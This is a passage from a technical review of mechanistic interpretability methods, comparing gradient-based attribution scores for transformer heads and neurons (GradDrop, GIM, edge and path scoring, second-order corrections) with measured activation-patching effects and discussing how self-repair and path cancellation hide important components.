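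A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so a gradient should capture this kind of opposition. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. That is plausible for their units, but they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and five steps are too few to rule out other smooth curves. The response also levels off once the signal is more than fully reversed. Setting an activation to zero can push the signal past that point on some prompts, so a gradient may predict the effect of patching between matched prompts better than the effect of removal.

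The amount of compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that copy the correct name in six Pythia models. They aimed for a similar loss of direct contribution in each model, then traced what offset that loss. The figures below are in logits, averaged over 2,000 prompts.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Less copy suppression | Other heads and MLP layers | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
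|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

In the three smallest models, compensation exceeds the loss, so the logit difference rises slightly. In the 12B model, compensation offsets only about a third of the loss. Gupta and colleagues also found compensation in GPT-2 XL, OPT models and Llama 3.1 8B.

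A small net response can hide larger changes. In the 12B model, the surviving heads, excluding the copy suppressors, compensated for only 0.07 logits in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. The backup responses may partly cancel one another, a possibility Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

In another experiment, removing the name-copying heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads weakened copy suppression, which suggests a direct dependence that a gradient could capture. Backup heads barely responded, so their response to a full ablation must depend on changes that reach them through other components. A gradient also includes these indirect routes, but at each nonlinear layer along them, the slope at the starting point may misestimate the full response.

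### Softmax redistribution

Compensation can also happen within a single head's attention. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If an experimenter removes the first position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if the experimenter removes both scores.

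The gradient hides these scores as well. Let a_j be the attention score for position j, s_j the resulting weight, and u_j the slope of the output logit z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂a_j = s_j (u_j − Σ_k s_k u_k)

The bracket compares position j with the weighted average of all positions. If every position with substantial weight has the same u, the bracket is close to zero, however large u is. This differs from saturation, where a single weight is near 0 or 1. With two weights of 0.5 and equal u, the softmax is at its steepest, but the gradient is zero because moving weight from one position to the other removes as much as it adds. Earlier heads that affect these scores through the queries or keys can also lose credit.

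For a single score this is real cancellation, because removing that score alone has no effect. Edin and colleagues argue that the score still deserves credit. They use Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so removing one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, but both are responsible. They would not give the same credit to a backup that starts contributing only after an ablation.

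Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the attention softmax at a temperature of 2, which means halving the scores first, so that the weights are more even.
- It treats the scale in each normalisation step as a constant, which takes the compensation from normalisation out of the gradient.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities: attention weights and values, queries and keys, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

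With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and slopes u of 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, it is about three times larger, at 0.015, including the factor of one half from differentiating the halved score. This is still small, considering that removing both scores would eliminate the output. If all three positions had the same slope, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

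Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models by ranking the input tokens, deleting them from the top and averaging the relative drop in the model's output. A larger drop means a better ranking. These are the results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies the backward pass, has no result for the Gemma model.

| Model | Plain gradient score | AttnLRP | GIM |
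|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | – | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

GIM clearly improves on the plain score, but its advantage over AttnLRP is small or absent here. The temperature change sometimes worsened the rankings on the Qwen model. The test deletes many tokens together, so it rewards a method for crediting redundant tokens. A method could do well on it and still poorly predict the effect of patching one component. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the improvement comes from undoing self-repair, since the temperature change alters the gradient in other ways.

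### How much compensation would hide a head

As the previous section showed, compensation makes a gradient score fragile only when it nearly equals the direct effect. With the 70% compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured, a direct effect of 1 leaves a total of 0.3. If the gradient estimates the direct effect exactly, it would have to overstate the compensation by 43% to bring the score to zero. For the heads removed from Pythia-12B, it would have to estimate the compensation at more than three times its true size. In Pythia-1.4B, an error of about 3% would be enough, but the true total there is only −0.027 logits, so a score of zero would be nearly right. These figures are averages over prompts, mostly for groups of heads or whole layers. For individual heads on individual prompts, compensation may be much closer to equaling the direct effect.

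Rushing and Nanda suggest that partial compensation may do little harm in practice because a few components matter far more than the rest. Even a large proportional reduction in these components' measured effects often leaves them near the top of the ranking. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, as are heads whose compensation is almost complete.

We therefore can't infer from the existence of compensation how often gradient scores are wrong. To do that, we would need both the gradient score and the measured effect of the same patch, for the same head and prompt, but removal experiments provide only the measured effect.

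## Dropping the gradient through one layer at a time

To find hidden cancellation, GradDrop recomputes the gradient score with one later layer's response left out. If layer 20 offsets a head's direct effect, the score without layer 20 will be large. The plain score doesn't indicate which layer to leave out, so Kramár and colleagues leave out each one in turn.

### The algorithm

For one pair of prompts, the steps are:

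1. Run the model on the reference prompt and save every component's output a′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every output a, along with the intermediate values that a backward pass needs.
3. For each layer ℓ from 1 to L, run a backward pass from the loss. At layer ℓ, set the gradient on everything that layer adds to the residual stream to zero, at all token positions, then continue to the earlier layers.
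4. Multiply a′ − a by the altered gradient, as in the plain score. This gives each component L scores, one per dropped layer.
5. Add up the absolute values of a component's L scores and divide by L − 1.

At the dropped layer, GradDrop leaves the gradient v as it is instead of replacing it with v + J_ℓᵀv. In the path sum, this turns the factor I + J_ℓ into I, which removes every path that enters layer ℓ and keeps all the others:

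score without layer ℓ = Σ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L_s/∂a, over the paths s that skip ℓ

Holding the layer's output at its clean value would have the same effect, because a fixed output doesn't respond to its input and so its slopes are all zero. Fixing the output this way changes no activations on the clean run, so all L backward passes can share one forward pass. Each score therefore estimates the effect of patching the component while layer ℓ keeps its clean output, which an experimenter could measure.

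Dropping a layer before the component leaves its score unchanged. Dropping the component's own layer gives zero, because the gradient never reaches the component's output. This is why the formula divides by L − 1. If dropping any later layer also leaves the score unchanged, the other L − 1 scores all equal the plain score, and the formula returns the plain score's absolute value.

A naive implementation of GradDrop adds L backward passes to the plain method. However, the pass that drops layer ℓ is identical to the ordinary pass until it reaches that layer, so it can start there from a saved gradient and go through only the ℓ − 1 earlier layers. Over all layers, this takes L(L − 1)/2 single-layer steps, or (L − 1)/2 full passes. The total is (L + 1)/2 full passes, including the ordinary one.

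For Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, GradDrop takes 18.5 backward passes, or about as much compute as 37 forward passes. An experimenter could instead use that compute to patch about 37 more components from the plain ranking. The extra compute is small when the candidates are millions of neurons at separate token positions, but Pythia-12B has only 1,440 heads. If the experimenter patches each head at all positions together, GradDrop is worth using only when it finds an important head that the plain ranking puts more than about 37 places below the cut-off.

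The extra computation must also be repeated for every prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for studying a single pair but not for averages over many pairs, because path cancellation depends on the pair.

### Average or maximum

In the earlier four-layer example, a head in layer 1 had a plain score of 0.1. Its true total effect was 0.5 in the case where the gradient overstated the indirect effect.

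| Layer dropped | Remaining path terms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 − 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | +3.0 − 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +3.0 − 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | +3.0 − 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 | 0.1 |

The GradDrop score is (0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.93. This is nearly twice the true effect, but a filter only needs to rank the head high enough for someone to patch it.

An alternative is to take the largest absolute score, which is 1.5 here. No published paper or public code appears to use the maximum, so there is no experimental evidence on how well it would work. We can still calculate how the two would differ in a deep model.

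Suppose a head in a 36-layer model has a direct effect of 5, and one later layer cancels it completely. Dropping that layer gives a score of 5, and dropping any other gives 0. Averaging the scores gives 5/35 = 0.14, while taking the maximum gives 5. The average is more diluted in deeper models, so the same head would average 0.45 in a 12-layer model and 0.06 in an 80-layer one.

The maximum can be up to L − 1 times the average form, and this example reaches that limit. The gap is smaller when several layers share the cancellation. If ten layers each offset the direct effect by 0.5, and no path enters more than one of them, dropping any one of the ten gives a score of 0.5. The maximum therefore falls from 5 to 0.5, while the average form stays at 0.14. Both are far below the direct effect because dropping one layer leaves at least nine of the ten opposing layers in place.

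The maximum has the opposite weakness when one layer does most of the cancelling. Suppose the direct effect is 5, one layer contributes −4.9, and the true total is 0.5. The plain score is 0.1. The average form gives (5 + 34 × 0.1)/35 = 0.24, about half the true effect, while the maximum gives 5, ten times the true effect. If many components had this pattern, the maximum would rank them all above a component with an effect of 2 and no cancellation. The average form gives these components lower scores, but it may also rank a hidden head too low to be found.

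### The requirements for the estimator

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for the GradDrop score:

- It should not be much smaller than the plain score, which would create new false negatives.
- It should usually not be much larger than the plain score, because patching false positives uses up compute.
- It should be much larger than the plain score when cancellation has hidden a component.

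They support these with bounds. Let k be the number of later layers that matter to a component. Dropping any layer other than these k and the component's own leaves the plain score unchanged, so

GradDrop score ≥ (L − 1 − k)/(L − 1) × |plain score|

With 36 layers and k = 5, the GradDrop score is at least 86% of the plain score. The guarantee is weaker in shallow models. In a four-layer model, a head in layer 1 might affect the prediction only through a chain that enters layers 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Dropping any of those three layers breaks the chain, and dropping layer 1 gives zero as always, so both forms of GradDrop give zero however large the plain score is. Including the plain score among the values compared would fix this for the maximum form. In a 12-layer model, a chain through three essential layers would lower the average form's score by 27%.

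The bound in the other direction uses S, the sum of the absolute values of all the path terms. No single score can exceed S, so

GradDrop score ≤ (L − 1 − k)/(L − 1) × |plain score| + k/(L − 1) × S

With 36 layers and k = 5, the GradDrop score can be three times the plain score only if S is at least 15 times the plain score. Kramár and colleagues think inflation of more than about threefold is generally unlikely, but some removal experiments in the previous section suggest that it may be common for certain heads. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the sizes of the opposing changes Gupta and colleagues measured added up to more than 50 times the size of the net change. However, these changes came from removing groups of heads and are not path terms.

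The third requirement depends on how much the score moves when layers drop out. Let α be the total of these movements over the k layers, divided by the gap between the plain score and the direct estimate. Kramár and colleagues show that GradDrop is certain to raise the score if

α × |direct estimate| > (2k + α) × |plain score|

In the four-layer example, dropping layer 2 moves the score by 1.4 and dropping layer 3 moves it by 1.1. The gap is 2.9, so α = 2.5/2.9 = 0.86. The left side is then 2.6 and the right side is 0.49, so the condition holds. The condition guarantees that the score rises, but the new score can still be low. In the dilution example it rises from 0 to 0.14, which would still put the head below every component that scores 0.2.

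If every indirect path enters just one later layer, α is at least 1. Kramár and colleagues consider a much smaller α possible but intuitively unlikely. A simple case in which α is zero has two later layers that would each erase the head's signal alone. Suppose the direct term is +3 and layers 2 and 3 both have a slope of −1 along the direction the head writes in. The path terms are then:

- direct: +3
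- through layer 2 only: −3
- through layer 3 only: −3
- through both: +3

The plain score is zero. If either layer 2 or layer 3 is dropped, the other still erases the signal, so every score is zero and both forms of GradDrop miss the head. Patrawala and colleagues found slopes near −1, which suggests that this arrangement may not be rare, but they did not check whether successive layers erase the same signal.

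### What GradDrop misses and overstates

GradDrop cannot separate opposing effects within a layer. If a head influences the prediction only through two heads in layer 3, with estimated contributions of +2 and −2, its score is zero whether or not that layer is dropped. If the true contributions were +2 and −1.5, both forms of GradDrop would miss the head's total effect of 0.5. GradDrop also cannot separate opposing effects at different token positions, because it drops a layer at all positions at once.

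Dropping the gradient through single heads and MLPs would separate these effects but take much more compute. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so this would take 156 backward passes without reuse, or about as much compute as 312 forward passes. Patching all 144 heads takes fewer than half as many forward passes and gives exact answers. Dropping single heads and MLPs makes sense only when there are far more components to score than to drop, as with neurons.

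The final normalisation step is not part of any layer, so GradDrop never removes it. Any compensation from normalisation remains in all the scores.

When the cancellation is real, GradDrop overstates the head's effect. It uses only gradients from the clean run, so it gives the four-layer head a score of 0.93 whether the true total is 0.5, 0.1 or −0.3. Determining the true total requires patching.

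Some researchers may want to find heads whose effects really do cancel. Total effects give low weight to a component when later layers compensate for its removal. Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop partly corrects for this, since one of its terms leaves out the compensation. However, if the researcher then ranks the heads by measured total effect, these heads will drop back down.

GradDrop does not make the individual path estimates more accurate. Zhang and Wang argue that earlier corrections, including those of Kramár and colleagues, fail because they account for curvature only at the patched component, not in later layers. This is a fair criticism of the recalculated attention weights described earlier, but not of GradDrop, which does not estimate curvature. GradDrop is meant to reveal large terms that offset each other, whether or not the gradient estimates them accurately. Zhang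 and Wang's second-order correction is meant to improve the estimate of the effect's size, while GradDrop can only make a head more likely to be patched.

That improvement can be very small. Zhang and colleagues ranked MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B with and without GradDrop, followed each ranking with patching, and found that the error was almost the same.

### Scoring edges separately

Another approach is to avoid adding the opposing terms together in the first place. Syed and colleagues score each edge, meaning a connection from one component's output to a later component's input:

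edge score = (change in the earlier component's output)ᵀ × (gradient at the later component's input)

This takes no more forward or backward passes than the plain score. The edges out of a head, including the one straight to the final output, add up to its plain score. If we treat each later layer as a single component, the head in the four-layer example has these edges:

| Edge from the head to | Path terms included | Edge score |
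|---|---|---|
| Final output | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Layer 2 | −1.8 + 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Layer 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | +0.1 |

Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so this head's strong edge to the output would keep the head in the circuit. Edge scores also reveal the cases that GradDrop misses. The table below compares the methods for a head in layer 1 of a four-layer model.

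| Case | Plain score | GradDrop, average | GradDrop, maximum | Largest edge, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Two heads in layer 3, +2 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Layers 2 and 3 each erase a direct effect of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Chain through layers 2, 3 and 4, total 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A head with a strong edge can still have a small total effect, because edge scores also show real cancellation. Their accuracy is limited too. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between edge scores and measured edge effects. Cancellation can also recur one step later, since an edge score adds up every route onward from the component the edge enters. The edge to layer 2 already combines −1.8 and +0.4. If those terms were equal in size, the edge would score zero, although the edges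 out of layer 2 would still show the two opposing routes.

For this reason, Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the edge version of their method. Edges already provide another way to find opposing paths, so GradDrop adds less, and it takes more compute. A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges at each position: 396 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 12 to MLP layers and one to the output. Each edge needs its own dot product. Scoring the edges of a large model can take more compute than the forward and backward passes, and GradDrop would multiply the number of dot products by L, or by (L + 1)/2 if duplicates are skipped.

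Edges that end at a single neuron still need the extra backward passes but not the extra dot products. The neuron's input is one number, so the edge score is a product of two numbers, and only the gradient depends on the dropped layer. An experimenter can therefore average the absolute gradient over dropped layers once per neuron and use the result for every edge into it.

### Scoring whole paths

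Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, go further and measure one complete path at a time. Take a path from component a through b and c to the output. Let f be the function each component computes and x its normal input. The method first changes the output of a to its value on another prompt, then passes the change along the path:

Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

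Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

The method adds Δ_c to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. To remove the path instead of replacing it, the method starts with Δ_a = −f_a(x_a). Only b receives the change in a, and only c receives the change in b. In ordinary edge patching, the changed output of b would reach every later component. Because the method recomputes each component instead of using its slope, saturation and curvature along the path do not distort the result.

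There are far too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits, adding one component at a time, and extend a partial path only if its effect reaches a threshold. They assume that no complete path matters more than the partial path it extends, but cancellation can break this assumption. If two earlier heads send +5 and −5 through the same later head, that head may write almost nothing to the output. The partial path from the later head onward then scores near zero, and the search discards both strong paths that lead into it.

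As written, the algorithm keeps only paths whose score is at or above a positive threshold. With a signed score, such as the drop in the right answer's logit, it would discard every path that lowers that logit. To find both sides of a cancellation, it would have to threshold the score's absolute value.

The search worked much better in GPT-2 Small than in the deeper Qwen-2.5. In GPT-2 Small, the removal version recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the edges in the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Brunello and colleagues also tested the replacement version on a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, where 0 is ideal. On the name task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, against 0.03 for gradient edge scores, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, against 0.15. Brunello and colleagues suspect the search found too few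 edges in the deeper model, which has many more possible paths.

A search can avoid wrongly discarding strong paths if it uses a true upper limit on the contribution of any full path that extends a partial one. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) do this for feedforward networks in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They move the input from a baseline to its actual value in small steps, and define a path's contribution by adding up the product of the slopes along the path at each step. The contributions of all paths then sum exactly to the change in the output, even in a nonlinear network. Path effects measured by patching generally don't sum to this change, because the effect of patching one path depends on which other paths are intact.

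The search always extends the partial path with the highest upper limit. It accepts a complete path only when the path's absolute contribution is at least as large as every remaining limit, so it finds the strongest paths of either sign. On a laptop, it handled a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths.

Liu and colleagues used the method to study a neuron in a small digit classifier that was highly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the correct answer. The neuron's downstream paths were strong but had opposing effects. Adding up the paths through each neuron in the next layer hid much of this opposition, because positive and negative paths through the same neuron canceled out.

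These contributions describe how the output changes as the whole input moves away from a baseline. A head's total over all its paths therefore does not estimate the effect of patching that head alone. Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not on transformers.

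## Gradient scores compared with measured patching effects

Kramár and colleagues compared gradient scores with measured patching effects for many components of Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They wanted to find out how often path cancellation hides an important component in a trained model, which can't be determined from the algebra of GradDrop.

### The Pythia experiments

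The searches over attention components and MLP neurons were separate. The attention search counts each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as its own component. Pythia-12B therefore has 86,400 attention components on a 15-token prompt, of which 21,600 are head outputs. The metric is the loss on the correct next token.

| Prompts | Clean prompt | Reference prompt |
|---|---|---|
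| City pair | "City: Barcelona, Country:" | The same with Beijing |
| Name pair | Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to | The same, but Ashley gives the drink |
| Random pair | A passage of ordinary text | An unrelated passage |
| 120 name pairs | The name task with six different names | A third name replaces the repeated one |
| 100 article pairs | An object that takes "a", such as a boat | An object that takes "an", such as an egg |

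They judged each method by the compute it needs to find the K components with the largest measured effects, including both calculating the scores and patching down the ranking until all K are found. For example, suppose the three most important components rank 1st, 2nd and 40th by gradient score. Finding them takes 40 patches, plus the equivalent of 4 forward passes for the scores, or 44 in total. If GradDrop moved the last component up to 5th in Pythia-12B, the search would take 5 patches plus about 39 forward passes for the scores, so the total would still be about 44. But if the component had started at rank 5,000, moving it to 5th would save nearly 5,000 patches.

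Gradient scores did well by this measure, beating patching in random order and several methods that patch components in groups. They were only somewhat less effective on the random pair, where the patch disturbs much more than one specific behaviour. They also missed few components, as shown by how much easier the search became when Kramár and colleagues required only 90% of the top K. GradDrop often looked worse on their summary measure of compute, which gives similar weight to small and large values of K, because its extra backward passes are wasted when there are no missed components to recover.

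They also devised a check for misses that doesn't use gradients. It patches random sets of components, each included with a probability of 1% or 3%, and compares the sets that contain a given component with those that don't:

estimated effect = average effect of sets with the component − average effect of sets without it

If effects add up, this difference is on average the component's own effect. If components interact in pairs, the average differs from that effect by the inclusion probability times the component's total interaction with the others. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024 gradient scores. In one experiment, this limit revealed the largest false negative fairly early. The check can catch false negatives from any cause, but it can't distinguish cancellation from saturation.

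### Most of the attention gain came from queries and keys

The correction for saturated attention described earlier gives a patched query the score

score = Σ_k (change in attention weight on position k) × ∂L/∂(weight on position k)

The correction for a key does the same for every query that attends to it. On the city pair in Pythia-12B, this accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components, and GradDrop added less. For many of the queries and keys that the plain score had missed, patching changed an attention weight substantially, as saturation would predict.

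This correction applies only to queries and keys, so the largest gain in these attention results came from them rather than from the head outputs that head attribution usually scores.

### The neurons that GradDrop recovered

GradDrop succeeded most clearly on the three MLP neurons mentioned earlier, also on the city pair in Pythia-12B. Their direct effect ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

Kramár and colleagues note that the ratio applies only to components with a direct connection to the output, which neurons at earlier token positions lack. The median ratio of 0 was taken across all neurons, including those without a direct connection, so it does not mean that nothing cancelled.

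GradDrop's success with the third neuron is better evidence of cancellation. Dropping a layer only removes some of a component's path terms, so the GradDrop score can exceed the plain score only if those terms have both signs. The published comparison shows ranks, and a rank can also improve because other scores fall, but that is unlikely to explain a drastic improvement. This neuron's indirect paths most likely cancelled one another.

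In heads too, a search for direct effect ratios above 1 would overlook cancellation at every position except the last.

### Many prompts, and patching in the other direction

GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because a component hidden on one pair usually has a reasonable score on others. If a head has an effect of 1 on all 120 name pairs and cancellation reduces its score to zero on five of them, its mean absolute score is still 0.96. Their recommendations follow from this:

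| Setting | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| One prompt pair | Gradient score with the query-key correction and GradDrop |
| Many pairs, attention components | Gradient score with the query-key correction |
| Many pairs, neurons | Plain gradient score |

Some gradient errors do not average out like this. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, often with the same sign. If near-exact cancellation is as sensitive to the prompt as the Pythia results suggest, it is unlikely to cause such persistent errors. Curvature or saturation that recurs on every prompt seems a more plausible cause, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

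All the Pythia results above come from patching reference activations into the clean run. Denoising does the reverse, patching clean activations into the reference run. On the name task, the full method, including GradDrop, produced notably worse rankings with denoising. Kramár and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation. The choice of metric mattered much less than the direction of patching.

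The lower accuracy of gradient scores for denoising matters because Nanda's original version of attribution patching uses that direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the same head can have very different effects in the two runs, so there is no reason to expect gradients to be equally accurate in both. But that doesn't explain why denoising is harder.

### Adding the second-order term

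Zhang and Wang try to correct the size of the estimate itself. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in the head output, Δ̂ the gradient score, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the head output. Their corrected score is

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

H describes how the slope changes as the head output changes. It accounts for all the computation between the head and the prediction, including how later layers respond. If a small error in the indirect effect makes the score 0.1 when the true total is 0.5, and that error is mostly second-order, the extra term restores most of the missing 0.4.

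A backward pass through the gradient calculation gives the product Hδ without building the whole matrix H. When the patch is large, one correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Gradient score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
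|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, but removes little of the error on factual prompts. The headline error reductions for attention heads are much better, at 72% to 90%, because they describe typical heads. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the median error fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. Typical heads had small errors to begin with, whereas false negatives are by definition heads with large effects.

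Some of the remaining error may have a source other than the linear approximation. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the patch. For a smooth model, the resulting score must converge to the measured effect as points are added. Yet on the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On the Gemma-2-2B facts it was 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. The plateau suggests that the scores and measurements also differ in some other way, such as in the exact patch or the numerical precision, but Zhang and Wang do not explain it.

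### What the reliability score detects

In the same notation, the reliability score introduced earlier is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A high value suggests that the score is unreliable but is not enough to identify the cause, which can be strong curvature along the patch or path cancellation that shrinks Δ̂.

When one Pythia-410M component with an error above 50% and one with a smaller error are picked at random, the component with the larger error has the higher R 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and Wang report that this figure exceeds 97% in every tested model when they exclude the quarter of components with the smallest measured effects. This is encouraging for finding false negatives, which have large measured effects, but researchers can't apply that filter until they have measured the effects by patching.

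They propose using R to decide which heads to correct. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. However, R already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has computed R can add the correction to every score without another pass. Flagging therefore saves compute only if the next step is more computationally intensive, such as the five-step correction or patching.

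The cost of that term depends on what it includes. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head in their comparisons, but elsewhere describe two passes that handle all heads together. The joint calculation gives head i the quantity

Σ_j δᵢᵀH_ijδ_j

where H_ij holds the second derivatives with respect to heads i and j. Only the term with j = i belongs to the patch of head i alone. The rest describe what happens when other heads change too. These cross terms are not small: in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that their combined size for a typical head was 77 times that of the head's own curvature, when they included all 1,152 heads.

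Calculating the term separately for each head avoids this problem but loses the speed advantage over patching. In the same model, Zhang and colleagues found that one such calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they could run the patches in batches. For about a thousand heads, patching every head is faster and leaves no approximation error.

### Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2

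Head 11 in layer 4, described at the start, is the best-documented false negative for a single attention head. It ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by gradient score. On the name task, its measured effect is 0.765 and its gradient score is 0.174. The second-order correction raises the score to 0.404, which recovers 39% of the difference, so higher-order terms or other errors must account for the rest.

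Zhang and Wang report that their correction finds all of the top 20 heads, while the plain score finds 19 (95%). The missed head must be this one, since the plain score ranks it outside the top 20. The same is true of the top 15 and the top 26. The correction barely changes the ranking of all 144 heads, whose rank correlation with the measured effects is 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

A miss like this matters to anyone studying the circuit, but it may not be due to cancellation. The head's reliability score, R, is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. If the gradient score had equalled the true effect and the second-order term had been the same, R would have been 0.30. Much of the excess therefore comes from the small gradient score in the denominator. Path cancellation would make the gradient score small, but any other cause of a low gradient score would also raise R.

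Zhang and Wang attribute the head's low gradient score to the size of the patch, which is large for heads with large outputs. They did not measure the head's direct and indirect effects or separate its downstream paths. The head works mainly by passing information to later heads, so a saturated softmax in one of those heads could also explain the low score. Cancellation across examples is a less likely cause, because their ranking comparisons average absolute scores over prompts.

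They also reverse the roles that Wang and colleagues found for two heads in the surrounding circuit, calling head 7 in layer 10 a name mover and head 9 in layer 9 a negative name mover. This reversal does not affect the measured scores.

### Are the earlier corrections only local?

Zhang and Wang criticize earlier corrections for using only local curvature, citing an experiment with MLP neurons. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the gradient score with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without any correction.

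This is good evidence that most of the error arises in later layers. A result from GPT-2 also supports this, as the curvature changes fastest along the patch for heads in the first layer, and the change gets steadily smaller towards the last layer. Gemma-2-2B did not show this trend.

The experiment doesn't test the earlier corrections, because neither the query-key correction nor GradDrop uses the curvature of a neuron's activation function. As the previous section noted, the criticism applies to the query-key correction but not to GradDrop, which works only on the responses of later layers.

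The description doesn't fit GIM either, since it also changes the backward pass through the layers after the scored head. Zhang and Wang found that GIM made the scores of the most important heads less accurate on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. These larger errors partly reflect a difference in purpose, since GIM is designed to credit redundant components.

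### Removing layer normalisation

Normalisation is an obvious possible cause among the later nonlinear steps, because every layer's input passes through it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing it from GPT-2. They replaced the varying scale in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals.

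They then compared gradient scores with measured patching effects on 480 name-completion prompts. They used the original GPT-2 Small, the version without normalisation, and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The gradient scores were no more accurate without normalisation. Compared with the control, the average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082 across layers), meaning that errors were slightly larger on average.

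This experiment patched the whole residual stream at one position rather than single heads, which should have made any improvement from removing normalisation easier to find. Kramár and colleagues show geometrically that a gradient approximates the effect of normalisation poorly when the patch turns the residual stream through a large angle, but fairly well when the patch is small compared with the stream. Patching one head usually makes a small change, so removing normalisation would probably help head scores even less. Fine-tuning may also have made the model depend more on other nonlinear steps, which could hide an improvement.

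Without normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, so a gradient gives the direct effect on a logit difference exactly. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in the model without normalisation. In the original model, a common estimate that holds the normalisation scale fixed was off by 49% on average for attention heads. Since the total scores did not improve when normalisation was removed, the remaining errors must come from the responses of later layers. Near-cancellation can hide a component when the direct effect is exact and the indirect effect is slightly wrong, but they did not check whether the two effects had opposite signs.

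### Has anyone isolated GradDrop's benefit for heads?

Kramár and colleagues come closest to isolating GradDrop's effect on attention heads. They show results for attention components with the query-key correction alone and then with GradDrop added, so the difference between the two is GradDrop's contribution. But these results combine queries, keys, values and head outputs, with no separate figure for head outputs, and they report direct effect ratios only for neurons. They also say that GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged in all their experiments, but this doesn't show how many of those false negatives were heads.

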